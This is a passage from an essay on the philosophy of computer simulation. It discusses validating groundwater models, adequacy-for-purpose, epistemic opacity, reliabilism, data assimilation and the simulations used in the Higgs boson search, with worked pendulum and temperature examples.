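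Their argument starts from the claim that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside can interfere, as in logic and mathematics. Suppose someone says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out, because her mother has died. She described her plans honestly but left out something that turned out to matter. Groundwater models are open in the same way. They require data on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but measuring that would mean digging up the site, so hydrologists measure it in only a few places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells.

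A model that matches the measurements may still be wrong, because a different model might match them too. A standard textbook case is a layer of ground between two canals a distance L apart, where rain soaks in at a steady rate R. If the water in both canals stands at height h₀, the height h of the water table at a distance x from one of them is given by

h² = h₀² + (R/K) x(L − x)

where K measures how easily water flows through the ground. Only the ratio of R to K appears in the formula. A modeller who doubles both will get exactly the same water table and match every well equally well. But twice as much water now flows through the ground, so a pollutant will reach the canal in half the time.

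Hydrologists often try to guard against this kind of error by calibrating a model on half their data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fails this test too. The modellers then adjust it further, so the test becomes part of the calibration.

Even a good match with the past does not guarantee a good forecast. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of old groundwater models with what had happened since. None of the models had predicted accurately. One such check they cite, published by the hydrologist Leonard Konikow in 1986, tested a model of central Arizona. It was an analogue simulation made of electrical components, which its builder had calibrated on about 40 years of records. Konikow compared its predictions for 1965 to 1974 with the actual changes in 77 wells. On average, it had predicted that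 the water would fall 22 metres further than it did, and the errors had a standard deviation of 14 metres. The modeller had assumed that people would pump far more water than they did, which accounts for the average error. But the largest errors were not in the places where the pumping figures were most wrong, so the model probably had other faults too.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partially confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further research. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that other writers disagreed about whether validation was essential, impossible, or limited to showing that a model is wrong.

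Part of this disagreement is about words. If validation means proving a model true, it is impossible, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general claim about nature can be proved either, so this part of their argument gives no special reason to distrust simulations. Their practical objection is more serious, because modellers can often adjust a groundwater model until it fits the data, and the conditions it assumes may change before anyone can test its forecast.

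### Adequate for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that calling a model "confirmed" can also cause it. People who hear that a model has passed a test may trust it on questions the test did not cover. Scientists also usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the whole model is true. Parker proposes testing whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Both versions of the groundwater model are adequate for predicting how far the water table will rise if rainfall increases by a tenth, but at most one is adequate for predicting when a pollutant will reach the canal.

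Parker calls a model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. This depends on more than how well the model matches its target. Accurate equations may be too complicated to explain anything to their users, and a good forecasting model may do badly when forecasters start it from poor data.

Scientists can sometimes test directly whether a model is adequate for its purpose. For example, they can compare a sample of a model's predictions with the actual output of a set of wind turbines to see whether the predictions are accurate enough. But a model of where radioactive material would go after a nuclear reactor accident needs to be tested before an accident happens. Scientists can test it on other materials released elsewhere, though success over flat ground would be little evidence that the model works for a reactor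 surrounded by hills.

Parker's main real-world example is a 2014 study of flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues needed a model that could compare many policies up to the end of the century, under several possible changes in climate. They could not test its long-range predictions, so they checked whether the model put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins. They also asked experts and local interest groups whether its responses were plausible, for instance whether changing the dikes reduced flood damage by a believable amount. The model passed, and they judged it fit for its purpose. Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

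Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a similar idea from researchers working on Yucca Mountain, who said that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case showing that the site complied with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this assumes the regulations are adequate. They are right that a model can be good enough for a badly chosen purpose. But this is an objection to the purpose, which is easier to debate once the modellers have stated it.

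Another objection, from the philosopher Joel Katzav, is that scientists often cannot tell whether a model is adequate for its purpose, as when a climate model is used to predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. Parker replies that scientists can then choose an easier purpose, such as finding out which changes are possible. This is sensible, although it may not give decision-makers what they asked for. Climate scientists already make some judgements about whether models are adequate for particular purposes. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they excluded some models from the sixth phase of CMIP, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

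The approach is also harder to apply when people do not know how others will use their work. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) raises this problem for models of data, using an example from research on microbes. The same problem could arise for a simulation whose builders do not know who will use its results.

### Strategies borrowed from experimenters

Experimenters also have to decide whether to believe a result when they do not know the right answer. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin listed strategies they use to check that a result does not come from a fault in the apparatus. For example, they test the apparatus on cases they already understand, or repeat the measurement with a different instrument. Parker argues in *Franklin, Holmes, and the Epistemology of Computer Simulation* (2008) that simulators have direct counterparts to these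 strategies. They can compare a program's output with known solutions, or solve the same equations by a different method. Using a different method is a better check than rerunning the original one with shorter steps, because two different methods are less likely to produce the same error.

These strategies help little if the modeller has adjusted the program to make sure it passes. Suppose a scientist thinks her model has an even chance of being adequate for predicting rainfall. She expects an adequate model to match past records closely 80 per cent of the time, and an inadequate one 20 per cent of the time. A close match then raises her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. But if she tuned the model until it matched, and could have done so even if it were inadequate, her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

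Parker thinks that even several of Franklin's strategies together may not be enough to justify belief in a result. The exception is what Franklin calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy, which is to rule out every plausible source of error and every alternative explanation. Parker argues that a slightly expanded version of this strategy is sufficient. Modellers can meet this demanding standard only if they have thought of all the plausible errors. The Arizona modeller would have had to consider that people might pump much less water than expected.

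Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, suggests a way to judge individual tests, based on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's work on experiments. Mayo calls a test of a hypothesis severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false. For a simulation, the question is whether the program would have been unlikely to give this output if the hypothesis were false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker complains that model evaluation too often does little more than set output and observations side by side. She wants philosophers to list the standard types of error in simulations and ways to look for each.

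The student's manufactured solution was a severe test for typing mistakes, but her convergence test was not, because the faulty program passed it too. The swings she used to calibrate the pendulum's drag could not severely test her law of drag, but much smaller swings could. Severe tests of this sort are harder to find for a storm or a climate, because modellers cannot choose the real system's starting conditions.

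### Techniques with a record

Much of modellers' confidence in a new simulation comes from methods that have worked before. Winsberg compares this to the way experimenters come to trust an instrument. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that experiments "have a life of their own", partly because scientists keep adapting and improving them over long periods, and their results can survive large changes in theory. Winsberg thinks the same is true of techniques for building simulations. Each time a technique gives results that agree with observations, pencil-and-paper analysis and physical intuition, or helps engineers build something that works, scientists have more reason to trust it.

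Winsberg's example is the Piecewise Parabolic Method, a way of computing flows that contain shock waves. It descends from von Neumann's artificial viscosity, but it allows jumps between cells instead of assuming that the flow is smooth. It then calculates how the two sides of each jump affect each other. Its developers used the theory of fluids as a guide, but the theory did not specify how to handle shocks that are too thin for the grid. Researchers have used versions of the method to simulate shock waves hitting gas bubbles in the laboratory, and also supernovae and supersonic jets in space.

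Hacking calls techniques that gain credibility in this way "self-vindicating", but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that the term could suggest they justify themselves simply by being used. On Winsberg's account, they must first succeed at something, and some successes count for more than others. Matching a laboratory photograph of a shock wave is good evidence, whereas matching the modeller's intuition is much weaker. Past successes must also be relevant to the new case. A method that works for gas bubbles may fail for a supernova, which nobody can photograph up close for comparison. A technique can also survive because many groups have copied it, as climate modellers do with code, so wide use doesn't show that it has a good record.

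### How much the checks depend on observation

Programmers can run convergence tests and use manufactured solutions without observing the target system, and could do so equally well for the weather on an imaginary planet. Validation requires comparing results with observations or experiments. Konikow needed water levels from real wells, the Dutch researchers needed records of past lake levels, and the Piecewise Parabolic Method is trusted partly because its results matched laboratory experiments.

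Arnold's view that simulation belongs to theory is therefore right about the run itself, but it does not fully explain why anyone should believe the result. A scientist who knew only the theory of fluids and the output of a supernova program would have much less reason to trust that output than one who also knew how the method had performed when tested against laboratory observations of shock waves. Those observations were not part of the run, though, so they do not make the run an experiment.

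Predictions made with pencil and paper also depend on past observations, because those observations are why people believe the theory. To trust her prediction for the pendulum without drag, the student needs little more than the evidence for Newton's mechanics, a measured value of g, and a check on her arithmetic. The improvised factor in the red giant simulation has no such general evidence behind it, so astronomers need other observations to justify using it. The more a simulation depends on such factors, the less accurate it is to call it pure theory.

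## Trusting a computation that nobody can follow

The student could check the 215 steps of her pendulum's first swing by hand in a day or two, but nobody could do this for a weather forecast. A processor that performs a billion operations a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person checking one every second, without sleeping, would need about 114,000 years. Scientists can judge a program without reading its steps by refining the grid and comparing the results with observations. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to justify trusting the result.

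Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that bear on whether its result is right. Such opacity is common and often temporary. For example, a colleague's program is opaque to a scientist until she has studied it. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements.

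Humphreys thinks simulations are essentially opaque to people because they are so fast. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) quotes his remark that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. But scientists need the speed, so they cannot remove the opacity.

Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for trust*, take "impossible" to mean impossible for people with limited time, space and mental capacity. It cannot mean logically impossible, since there is no contradiction in the idea of a person reading a trillion steps. Durán and Formanek also distinguish two ways of failing to know the steps. A scientist may have no access to them, for instance because the machine discards each value after using it, a problem that more storage would solve. Or she may have a complete record but no time to check it.

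Newman (2016), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, blames opacity on bad software engineering instead of human limits. Well-designed software consists of modules that programmers can test and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details. Standard routines, for example, are designed so that a programmer who needs a square root normally sees only the input and output.

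Dividing a program into modules does not let anyone read every step, but the student may not have to. If she has checked her rule for updating the angle, she does not need to check it again each of the million times the program applies it, so the number of steps somewhat exaggerates the problem. She does still need to know how the errors add up, because Phillips's simulated atmosphere followed sensible rules at every step and still blew up.

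### Too many paths to test

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, locate the difficulty in the way programs branch. A program may contain an instruction such as "if the mass is less than 10 units, go to line 100". Each instruction of this kind can double the number of paths through the program. Symons and Horner estimate that there is about one for every ten lines, so a program of M lines has roughly

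2^(M/10)

paths. For 1,000 lines this is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Testing one path a second would take about three trillion times the age of the universe, and most scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

Scientists who cannot examine a whole population usually take a sample. Symons and Horner argue that this fails for software, because the usual statistical methods treat errors as random variables and branching violates that assumption. A bridge that holds lorries of 10 and 12 tonnes will almost certainly hold one of 11, but a program can be right for inputs of 10 and 12 and wildly wrong for 11, because 11 sends it down a faulty branch.

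This is a good reason not to generalise from a few hand-picked tests, but it does not rule out sampling. Suppose testers choose 3,000 sets of inputs at random from those that users will actually enter, and the program gets them all right. If it failed on one such input in a thousand, the chance of this clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The number of paths does not appear in the calculation, just as a pollster's margin of error hardly depends on the size of the country. Testers who draw the inputs by a random procedure also do not have to verify afterwards that their sample was random, which Symons and Horner say would take impossibly long.

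The calculation works only if the testers know the right answer in all 3,000 cases and future inputs resemble the sampled ones. People who run simulations often cannot meet either condition. Even when they can, the result limits how often the program fails but not how large its errors are. Symons and Horner are therefore right that scientists usually do not know how errors are distributed in their software, but this is mainly because scientists lack known answers to check the output against, not because programs branch.

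Some evidence suggests that the errors can be large. Symons and Horner cite Les Hatton's 1997 study of about 15 scientific programs from different fields, each at least 50,000 lines long. None gave results with more than one reliable digit. Symons and Horner also mention nbody6, a widely used simulation of bodies attracting one another by gravity. Its 30,000 lines contain about 10,000 operations that mix numbers stored with different precision, and removing these changed the results. This is weaker evidence, because the motion of many attracting bodies is chaotic and the averages that astronomers want may not have changed.

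Designers can sometimes keep the number of paths small. Pacemaker software, for example, usually has few branches so that engineers can test them all. Climate modellers do not have this option, and adding code to catch errors gives them more branches to test. Proving mathematically that a program is correct would cover every path at once. Symons and Horner accept that such methods work for some programs but think that in general they take about as long as testing the paths.

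### Relying on a simulation by default

Entitlement is a right to rely on something without having evidence for it. Alvarado's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, gives the example of a driver who goes through a green light without first finding out whether a car approaching from the side will stop at its red one. She loses the entitlement if she sees the other car swerving. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to rely on their senses and on what others tell them, because most ordinary knowledge depends on doing so. In 1998 he extended the idea to mathematical proofs that use computers.

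Barberousse and Marion Vorms applied it to simulations in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they describe a chain of support that runs from the mathematics, methods and experts behind a simulation to its output. Beisbart, who argued along similar lines in 2017, thinks it is reasonable to treat opaque simulations like testimony and trust them on the assumption that they work. On either account, a scientist could use a colleague's ocean model without inspecting it first.

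In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) reject this approach. Burge's argument about proofs assumes that the computer preserves the mathematical justification for its output, so that we have the same reasons to believe the output as any other piece of mathematics. This assumption fails for simulations. The improvised factor in the red giant program, for example, is not a theorem, and whether it works is an empirical question. Symons and Alvarado add that we do not trust a person's sums just because the rules of arithmetic are sound, since we also want to know how well she applies them.

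Symons and Alvarado also think that scientists already have reason to doubt complex simulations. These are often new, or combine existing parts in untried ways, which makes them more like the swerving car than the ordinary one. Symons and Alvarado want an account of trust that distinguishes a scientist using an opaque computer from a believer consulting an oracle. They argue that the scientist's trust should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. They make the same demand of philosophers who base trust on the modellers' skill, because that skill matters only if it leads to correct results.

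Entitlement seems to describe someone like Jane, who reads a forecast and knows little about how forecasters made it. Her belief in the forecast may be reasonable, but if nobody had ever tested the forecasting system, its reasonableness would not make it more likely to be true. Entitlement can explain why one person may rely on checks that others have made, but not what those checks have to show.

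### Judging the process by its record

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman compared this to making coffee, where a good espresso is a reason to expect another tomorrow only if it came from a reliable machine. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They argue that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's output if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if it is essentially opaque to them.

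Goldman did not require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They list four sources of evidence, all outside the computation itself:

- verification and validation;
- agreement among models that differ in structure;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong evidence and expert knowledge weak on its own, but they have no way to measure the strength of evidence. Each source of evidence must also be reliable. For example, scientists cannot trust a run of Schelling's segregation model if the routine meant to place the agents at random fails to do so. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. In many of the best cases, it ends with observations.

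Humphreys raised a difficulty about rare but serious errors. One such error hardly changes a program's long record of success, but he argues that if it is bad enough, it should end our trust in the program. Durán illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. In its guidance program, a number related to its horizontal speed had been too large for a 16-bit space, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The engineers had taken this part of the program from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked.

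Durán replies that such errors show that the evidence for the program's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán suggests running the program again to rule out bad luck, because an error that recurs under the same conditions is almost certainly systematic. Rerunning helps people repair a program after it fails, but it does not help people decide whether to launch. Durán's other suggestion, to state the conditions under which a program is reliable, is more useful. The Ariane 4 flights did not test the program at the speeds of Ariane 5, just as swings from 60 degrees did not test the student's law of drag for swings from 10 degrees.

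Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that evidence from outside a device is not enough to judge whether it is reliable. People must also know what kinds of errors it makes and where they come from. Suppose two forecasting programs are each right on 95 days out of 100, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever there is a thunderstorm. An airport should not treat the two programs alike, despite their identical overall records.

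A reliabilist can answer that the second program is reliable in calm weather and unreliable in storms. But someone has to discover that storms are the relevant condition, either from a long list of failures or by understanding how the program works. Alvarado is right that nobody can learn this from a success rate alone. However, understanding a failure does not require reading every step. Arakawa studied the equation and the grid and worked out how to prevent the explosion in Phillips's atmosphere, though the computation remained as opaque as before in Humphreys's sense.

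### Simulations as instruments

Alvarado (2021), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, argues that simulations belong with telescopes and thermometers as technical artefacts, meaning physical things that people design for a purpose, and that philosophers have compared them with the wrong things. A simulation differs from a model, which can exist on paper, because it does nothing until a machine runs it. It is not an experiment either, because scientists use it within a study and the two can fail separately, as when a good telescope is used in a badly planned observation.

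If this is right, trust in the theory does not automatically extend to the simulation. Someone who accepts the laws of optics can still doubt a particular telescope built on them. Scientists accepted telescopes after long and varied trials, and Alvarado thinks simulations must earn trust in the same way. In the dissertation, Alvarado requires strong theoretical principles, properly curated data, and empirical evidence for the results, and concludes that the present widespread use of simulations may be hard to justify.

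Some philosophers object that simulation is too varied to count as an instrument, since it involves many skills, communities and components. Alvarado replies that the same was true of Galileo's telescopes. The two sides are also partly talking about different things, since a program running on a machine can be an instrument even if the whole study around it is a practice.

The instrument view may not do away with the middle ground. Alvarado says simulations seem to lie between theory and experiment because instruments in general do, since people build them with the help of theory and use them in experiments. On this account, the middle position is not special to simulations, because microscopes and other instruments share it, but "between theory and experiment" is still a fair description of where simulations are used in scientific work.

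Alvarado also makes the bolder claim, following the philosopher Davis Baird, that instruments are a separate source of knowledge. The comparison with telescopes does not support this for simulations. A telescope takes in light from a star, so an astronomer may see something that she had no theoretical reason to expect. A running simulation has no such contact with its target. Alvarado deliberately defines instruments to include devices that never interact with what they are used to study. That makes it easier to call simulations instruments, but harder to conclude that they are a source of knowledge about the world. A slide rule is also an instrument whose accuracy engineers had to establish, but it did not give them a third source of knowledge beside observation and inference.

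The instrument view is more successful as an account of trust, where the argument view was weakest. Alvarado argues that people have reason to believe the machine and the program work properly only if someone has tested them. Some simulations are far better tested than others, which also counts against assigning all simulations a fixed rank between theory and experiment.

### When a fitted function replaces a formula

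Neural networks add another kind of opacity. Each network contains many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the output matches a set of examples. Kawamleh doubts that neural networks can reliably replace cloud formulas in climate models but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, sees why scientists want to use them. Networks can approximate any deterministic non-linear function, and physical equations cannot adequately represent convection, the rising of warm air, in a global model.

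The pendulum shows what can go wrong. Suppose the student does not know that gravity's pull depends on sin θ, so she fits a curve to measurements between 0 and 60 degrees and gets

0.9976θ − 0.1556θ³

with θ in radians. In that range the curve is within a quarter of 1 per cent of sin θ. She then replaces the string with a light rod, so that the bob can swing higher, and releases it from 150 degrees. There sin θ is 0.5, but her curve gives −0.18, and gravity in her program pushes the bob upwards. Nothing in the measurements had warned her. A climate model faces a similar risk if a warmer world produces conditions outside those in the network's examples.

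Ordinary parametrisations can also fail outside the range modellers tuned them for, so neural networks differ from them only in degree. A physicist who knows that a drag formula assumes slow motion can say in advance when to distrust it, but usually can't tell when to distrust a network by inspecting the numbers inside it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that accuracy does not justify believing a program's output unless that output is connected to established knowledge. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. They reported that it could tell people convicted or wanted for crimes from others with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán argues that this did not justify believing that anyone was a criminal, because nothing in the program drew on what researchers know about crime. Scientists can make the connection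 by building accepted theory into the program or by testing its output against other knowledge afterwards. Durán also cites Helen Meskhidze's work on astrophysics, where networks succeed partly because physical laws are built into them.

The longer users must wait to check a learned component, the more theory it probably needs. Weather forecasters can compare a learned cloud formula with the next day's weather, and will soon have a record of its errors. Climate modellers who use such a formula to project the climate at the end of the century cannot wait for that record, so they rely more on physical reasons to think the formula will still hold.

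## Simulations inside measurements and experiments

Forecasters use each day's readings to check the previous forecast and to start the next one. A large weather model can need a hundred million or more starting values, one for each variable at each point of its grid, and there are far fewer instruments than that. Forecasters therefore combine the readings with the previous forecast for the same moment, which is called data assimilation. The simulation thus helps them find out what the weather is like now, which makes it harder to separate observation from calculation.

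### Combining a forecast with a thermometer reading

Suppose the forecast for a town at noon is 20.0 degrees, with a standard error of 2, and a thermometer in the town reads 18.0, with a standard error of 1. (The standard error is roughly the typical size of the mistake.) If neither source tends to be too warm or too cold, and their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average gives each value a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error:

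(20.0/2² + 18.0/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 23.0/1.25 = 18.4

The standard error of this average is

1/√(1/2² + 1/1²) = 0.89

The thermometer gets four fifths of the weight, but the forecast still makes the average slightly more precise than the thermometer alone. In 1988 the meteorologists Bengtsson and Shukla suggested treating a realistic forecast model as a "unique and independent observing system". Parker (2017), in *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation*, disagrees, because the forecast starts from earlier readings. The forecast adds what the model's equations imply about the present, given those readings.

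Weather centres have to combine readings from many places and times. One method looks for a whole stretch of simulated weather that fits them. Parker illustrates it with a pendulum, and the student's will do. She takes several rough readings of the bob's position over a few seconds, and has an earlier forecast of its starting position. For any starting position x₀, her program computes where the bob should be at each later reading. She looks for the start that makes this quantity as small as possible:

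J = (x₀ − f)²/s² + Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)²/sᵢ²

Here f is the forecast for the start and s its standard error. The yᵢ are the readings, the sᵢ their standard errors, and the xᵢ the positions the program computes for the same moments. If the only reading is at the start, J is smallest at the weighted average, which would be 18.4 for the town. With many readings, the final estimate is a complete swing that obeys the program's equations, so it is itself the output of a simulation, and it may not pass exactly through any of the readings.

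### Weather records for places without instruments

Since the 1990s researchers have also applied these methods to past decades, a practice called reanalysis. They divide the period into windows of, for example, 12 hours, and combine the surviving readings from each window with a forecast from a model that stays the same throughout. This produces a record with a value for every grid point. Climate scientists use such records to test climate models and to look for the effects of greenhouse gases, and many simply call the records observations.

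Suppose a second town has no thermometer, and its forecast is 25.0 degrees with a standard error of 2. If the forecasts for the two towns tend to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the reading from the first town is also evidence about the second. The first forecast was 2 degrees above the reading, so the second needs a correction of

(0.5 × 2 × 2)/(2² + 1²) × (18.0 − 20.0) = −0.8

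This gives 24.2 degrees, with a standard error of 1.8. The estimate still depends mainly on the model, which supplied the 25.0 figure. If a local wind that the model cannot represent had cooled only the second town by 5 degrees, the estimate would still be 24.2.

Missing instruments can also produce false trends. If the model is always 3 degrees too warm at a place without a thermometer, the record will be too. Once somebody installs a thermometer there, the model's forecast gets only a fifth of the weight and the error falls to 0.6 degrees. The record then shows a cooling of 2.4 degrees that never happened. Researchers keep the model fixed because changing it could cause false jumps, but this does not help when the instruments change.

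The values that fill gaps in the observations can still be accurate. One day in 1985, a technical fault stopped the transmission of many readings from North Africa, and the assimilation system filled the gap from the forecast. Its wind map showed a large vortex, and satellite observations that the system had not used confirmed it.

A more demanding test comes from the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which goes back to 1871. Over land, it uses surface pressure readings but no thermometer readings. Gilbert Compo and colleagues reported in 2013 that it showed much the same warming over land as thermometers did. Some sceptics had blamed the apparent warming on badly placed thermometers and the heat of growing cities, neither of which affects barometers. However, the two records differed by somewhat more than their stated uncertainties allowed, which Compo and colleagues took as a sign that those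 uncertainties were too small, especially for the reanalysis.

### Does this count as measurement?

Parker draws on the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal, who hold that a measurement requires a physical interaction with the thing measured. The investigator then infers a value from the instrument's final state, using a model of the measuring process. A simulation alone is not a measurement on this view, but the investigator can use one to make the inference. For instance, a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, so the investigator has to calculate the tea's original temperature from the reading. If the calculation needs a simulation, the simulation's output is the corrected measurement.

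Data assimilation could therefore be a measurement, in the same way as weighing someone on three scales and averaging the results. Parker nevertheless calls it a measuring practice "still under development", mainly because nobody knows its errors well enough. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against a reference standard, but nobody has a complete and accurate record of the atmosphere against which to check a reanalysis. The errors of a forecast also vary with the weather. Uncertainty about these errors matters even where there are instruments. If the forecast for the first town had a standard error of 4, but forecasters assumed it was 2 when combining the forecast with the reading, their estimate would have a standard error of 1.13, which is worse than using the reading alone.

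It is also unclear what a single grid value measures. Scientists often treat it as the average for a block of air, but the numerical methods only ensure that patterns over several grid points and time steps resemble a solution of the equations. Some climate scientists warn against equating reanalysis with real observations. Parker agrees, because researchers have not established the errors in the values or what the values mean. If they could, the objection would disappear, even though a simulation is involved.

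Lusk (2016), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, argues more generally that some simulations produce data that are both empirical and new. He answers the usual objection, that a simulation has no contact with its target, by arguing that one step in most measurements has no such contact either. Someone reading a mercury thermometer infers the temperature from the length of the column, using a rule that the manufacturer built into the scale. A simulation that starts from measured values also applies a rule to them. If using a rule made the result non-empirical, temperatures and most of the other quantities physicists measure would not be empirical data.

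The argument about novelty is similar. If a simulated value is not new because it follows from the readings and the program, then a temperature is not new either, because it follows from the length of the thermometer's column and the scale. If taking the reading counts as part of measuring a temperature, the readings that start a simulation should count as part of the simulation study. Lusk also requires scientists to have assessed the simulation's accuracy and worked out the uncertainty of its results, but admits that they often can't. A simulation with invented starting values does not qualify.

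Lusk is right that a result does not become less empirical just because the calculation behind it is long. But this is compatible with Beisbart and Norton's view that a simulation only draws inferences. In each of Lusk's cases, the readings come from contact with the world, and the simulation calculates what they imply about something else.

### From a collision to the Higgs boson

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used simulations at nearly every stage of their search for the Higgs boson. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicted this particle as part of its account of how other particles get their mass. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, looked for it in proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so the detectors can register only its decay products, such as two photons. *Impact of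 Detector Simulation in Particle Physics Collider Experiments* (2017) explains that physicists had already used simulation to design the detectors and the analysis around the kinds of event the theory predicted.

*Computer simulations and experiments* (Massimi and Bhimji 2015) describes how the ATLAS team simulates a collision. A program first uses theory and random numbers to choose which particles come out of the collision. A second program, Geant4, computes how the detector would respond to them, based on a detailed description of the detector's materials and electronics. Reconstruction software then infers particles and energies from the detector signals. The team had simulated more than 10 billion collisions on a network of more than 100,000 computing cores.

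**Detector response.** A real photon sets off a shower of other particles in the detector, and the electronics record pulses. To work back from the pulses to the photon's energy, physicists use simulated photons whose energy they know. From the energies E₁ and E₂ of two photons and the angle θ between them, they calculate the mass of the particle that produced them:

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

Two photons with energies of 70 and 80 GeV and an angle of 113 degrees between them, for instance, give a mass of about 125 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a proton has a mass of slightly less than one GeV.) If the simulated detector led physicists to overestimate every photon's energy by 1 per cent, the calculated mass would be 1 per cent too high. They guard against this by checking the energies against particles whose mass they already know, such as the Z boson.

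**Expected background.** Ordinary collisions also produce pairs of photons, so no single event proves that a Higgs boson was there. Physicists have to count events and estimate how often the process they are looking for occurs:

rate = (N − N_B)/(εL)

N is the number of events counted, N_B is the background, or the number expected without the new particle, and L measures how many collisions there were. The efficiency, ε, is the share of the relevant decays that the detector and the analysis pick up. According to *Validation of the Simulation of Collision Events at the LHC* (2018), both N_B and ε come from simulation, but for the photon pairs, ATLAS estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the real events and used simulated events to choose and test the curve.

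ATLAS also searched for decays into four electrons or muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Between 120 and 130 GeV it found 13 such events. It had estimated, partly from simulation, that known processes would produce about 4.9. If that estimate was right, chance alone would produce 13 or more about once in 590 tries. If the true figure was 7, it would happen about once in 37, which would be weak evidence for a new particle.

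According to simulated decays, a Higgs boson with a mass of 125 GeV should have added about 5.3 events to the expected background. The actual excess was 8.1, which was compatible with the prediction because counts of this size typically vary by three or four. For the photon pairs, *Computational Particle Physics for Event Generators and Data Analysis* (2013) describes the published graphs, which show a small bump in the real data beside a line for the background plus a simulated Higgs signal.

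In 2012, ATLAS combined several kinds of decay and reported a new particle with a mass of 126.0 GeV and an excess of 5.9 standard deviations. Background alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 600 million tries. CMS reported 125.3 GeV and 5.0 standard deviations, which is the usual threshold for claiming a discovery.

The claim that there was a new particle depended mainly on the background estimate. Physicists were slower to claim that it was the Higgs boson, which also required comparing its decays with the predicted ones. *Computational Particle Physics* remarked in early 2013 that nobody yet dared to call it that.

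### Trusting an experiment that contains simulations

Boge discusses "simulation-infected" experimental results in *TUNE IN AND FIND OUT*, a short piece for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. The worry is that a feature of the result might come from the simulation and not from nature. Boge's answer is to compare analyses that use simulated data in different ways. In the template method, physicists simulate the experiment for a range of values of the quantity they want to measure, and find which simulated histogram best matches the real one. The student could measure gravity this way. Her program gives a period of 2.176 seconds if g is 9.6 and 2.132 seconds if it is 10.0. Her stopwatch shows 2.153 seconds for the real bob, so g must be about 9.81.

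The matrix element method instead calculates as much as possible directly from theory, and uses a formula for how the detector responds. Boge calls agreement between different methods "methodological robustness". Such agreement is useful because each method rules out different ways the result could be an artefact. But the methods are not fully independent, because physicists usually use simulated data to set the values in the detector formula, and both methods use simulated background events. Their agreement therefore does not rule out a fault in what they share, as with climate models that share code. The agreement between ATLAS and CMS is better evidence in one respect, since the two teams built different detectors, but both used Geant4 to simulate them.

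Morrison, who regards some simulations as measurements, wrote in 2015 that the discovery of the Higgs boson was possible only with simulation. Krämer, Schiemann and Zeitnitz replied in 2024 that simulation was not necessary at any of the points where Morrison thought it was. *The (un)necessity of computer simulations*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, reports their argument and criticises both sides for not making clear what "necessary" means in practice. The post's pessimistic guess is that the search would have taken ten years longer without simulation, and it adds that such a delay might have ended the search's funding.

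If Krämer and colleagues are right, physicists could, given time, have replaced the simulations with other calculations and further measurements, but nobody suggests that they could have replaced the collisions. Simulation may therefore have been indispensable in practice, but that would not make it a source of knowledge in the way the collisions were.

### Morrison and Giere on whether models measure

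Morrison's argument for treating some simulations as measurements, first published in 2009, starts from the role of models in ordinary experiments. A physicist who uses a pendulum to measure gravity needs a model of the pendulum to turn its period into a value for g. The student can confirm this. If she puts her measured period of 2.153 seconds into the textbook formula for small swings, she gets

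g = 4π²L/T² = 4π² × 1/2.153² = 8.52

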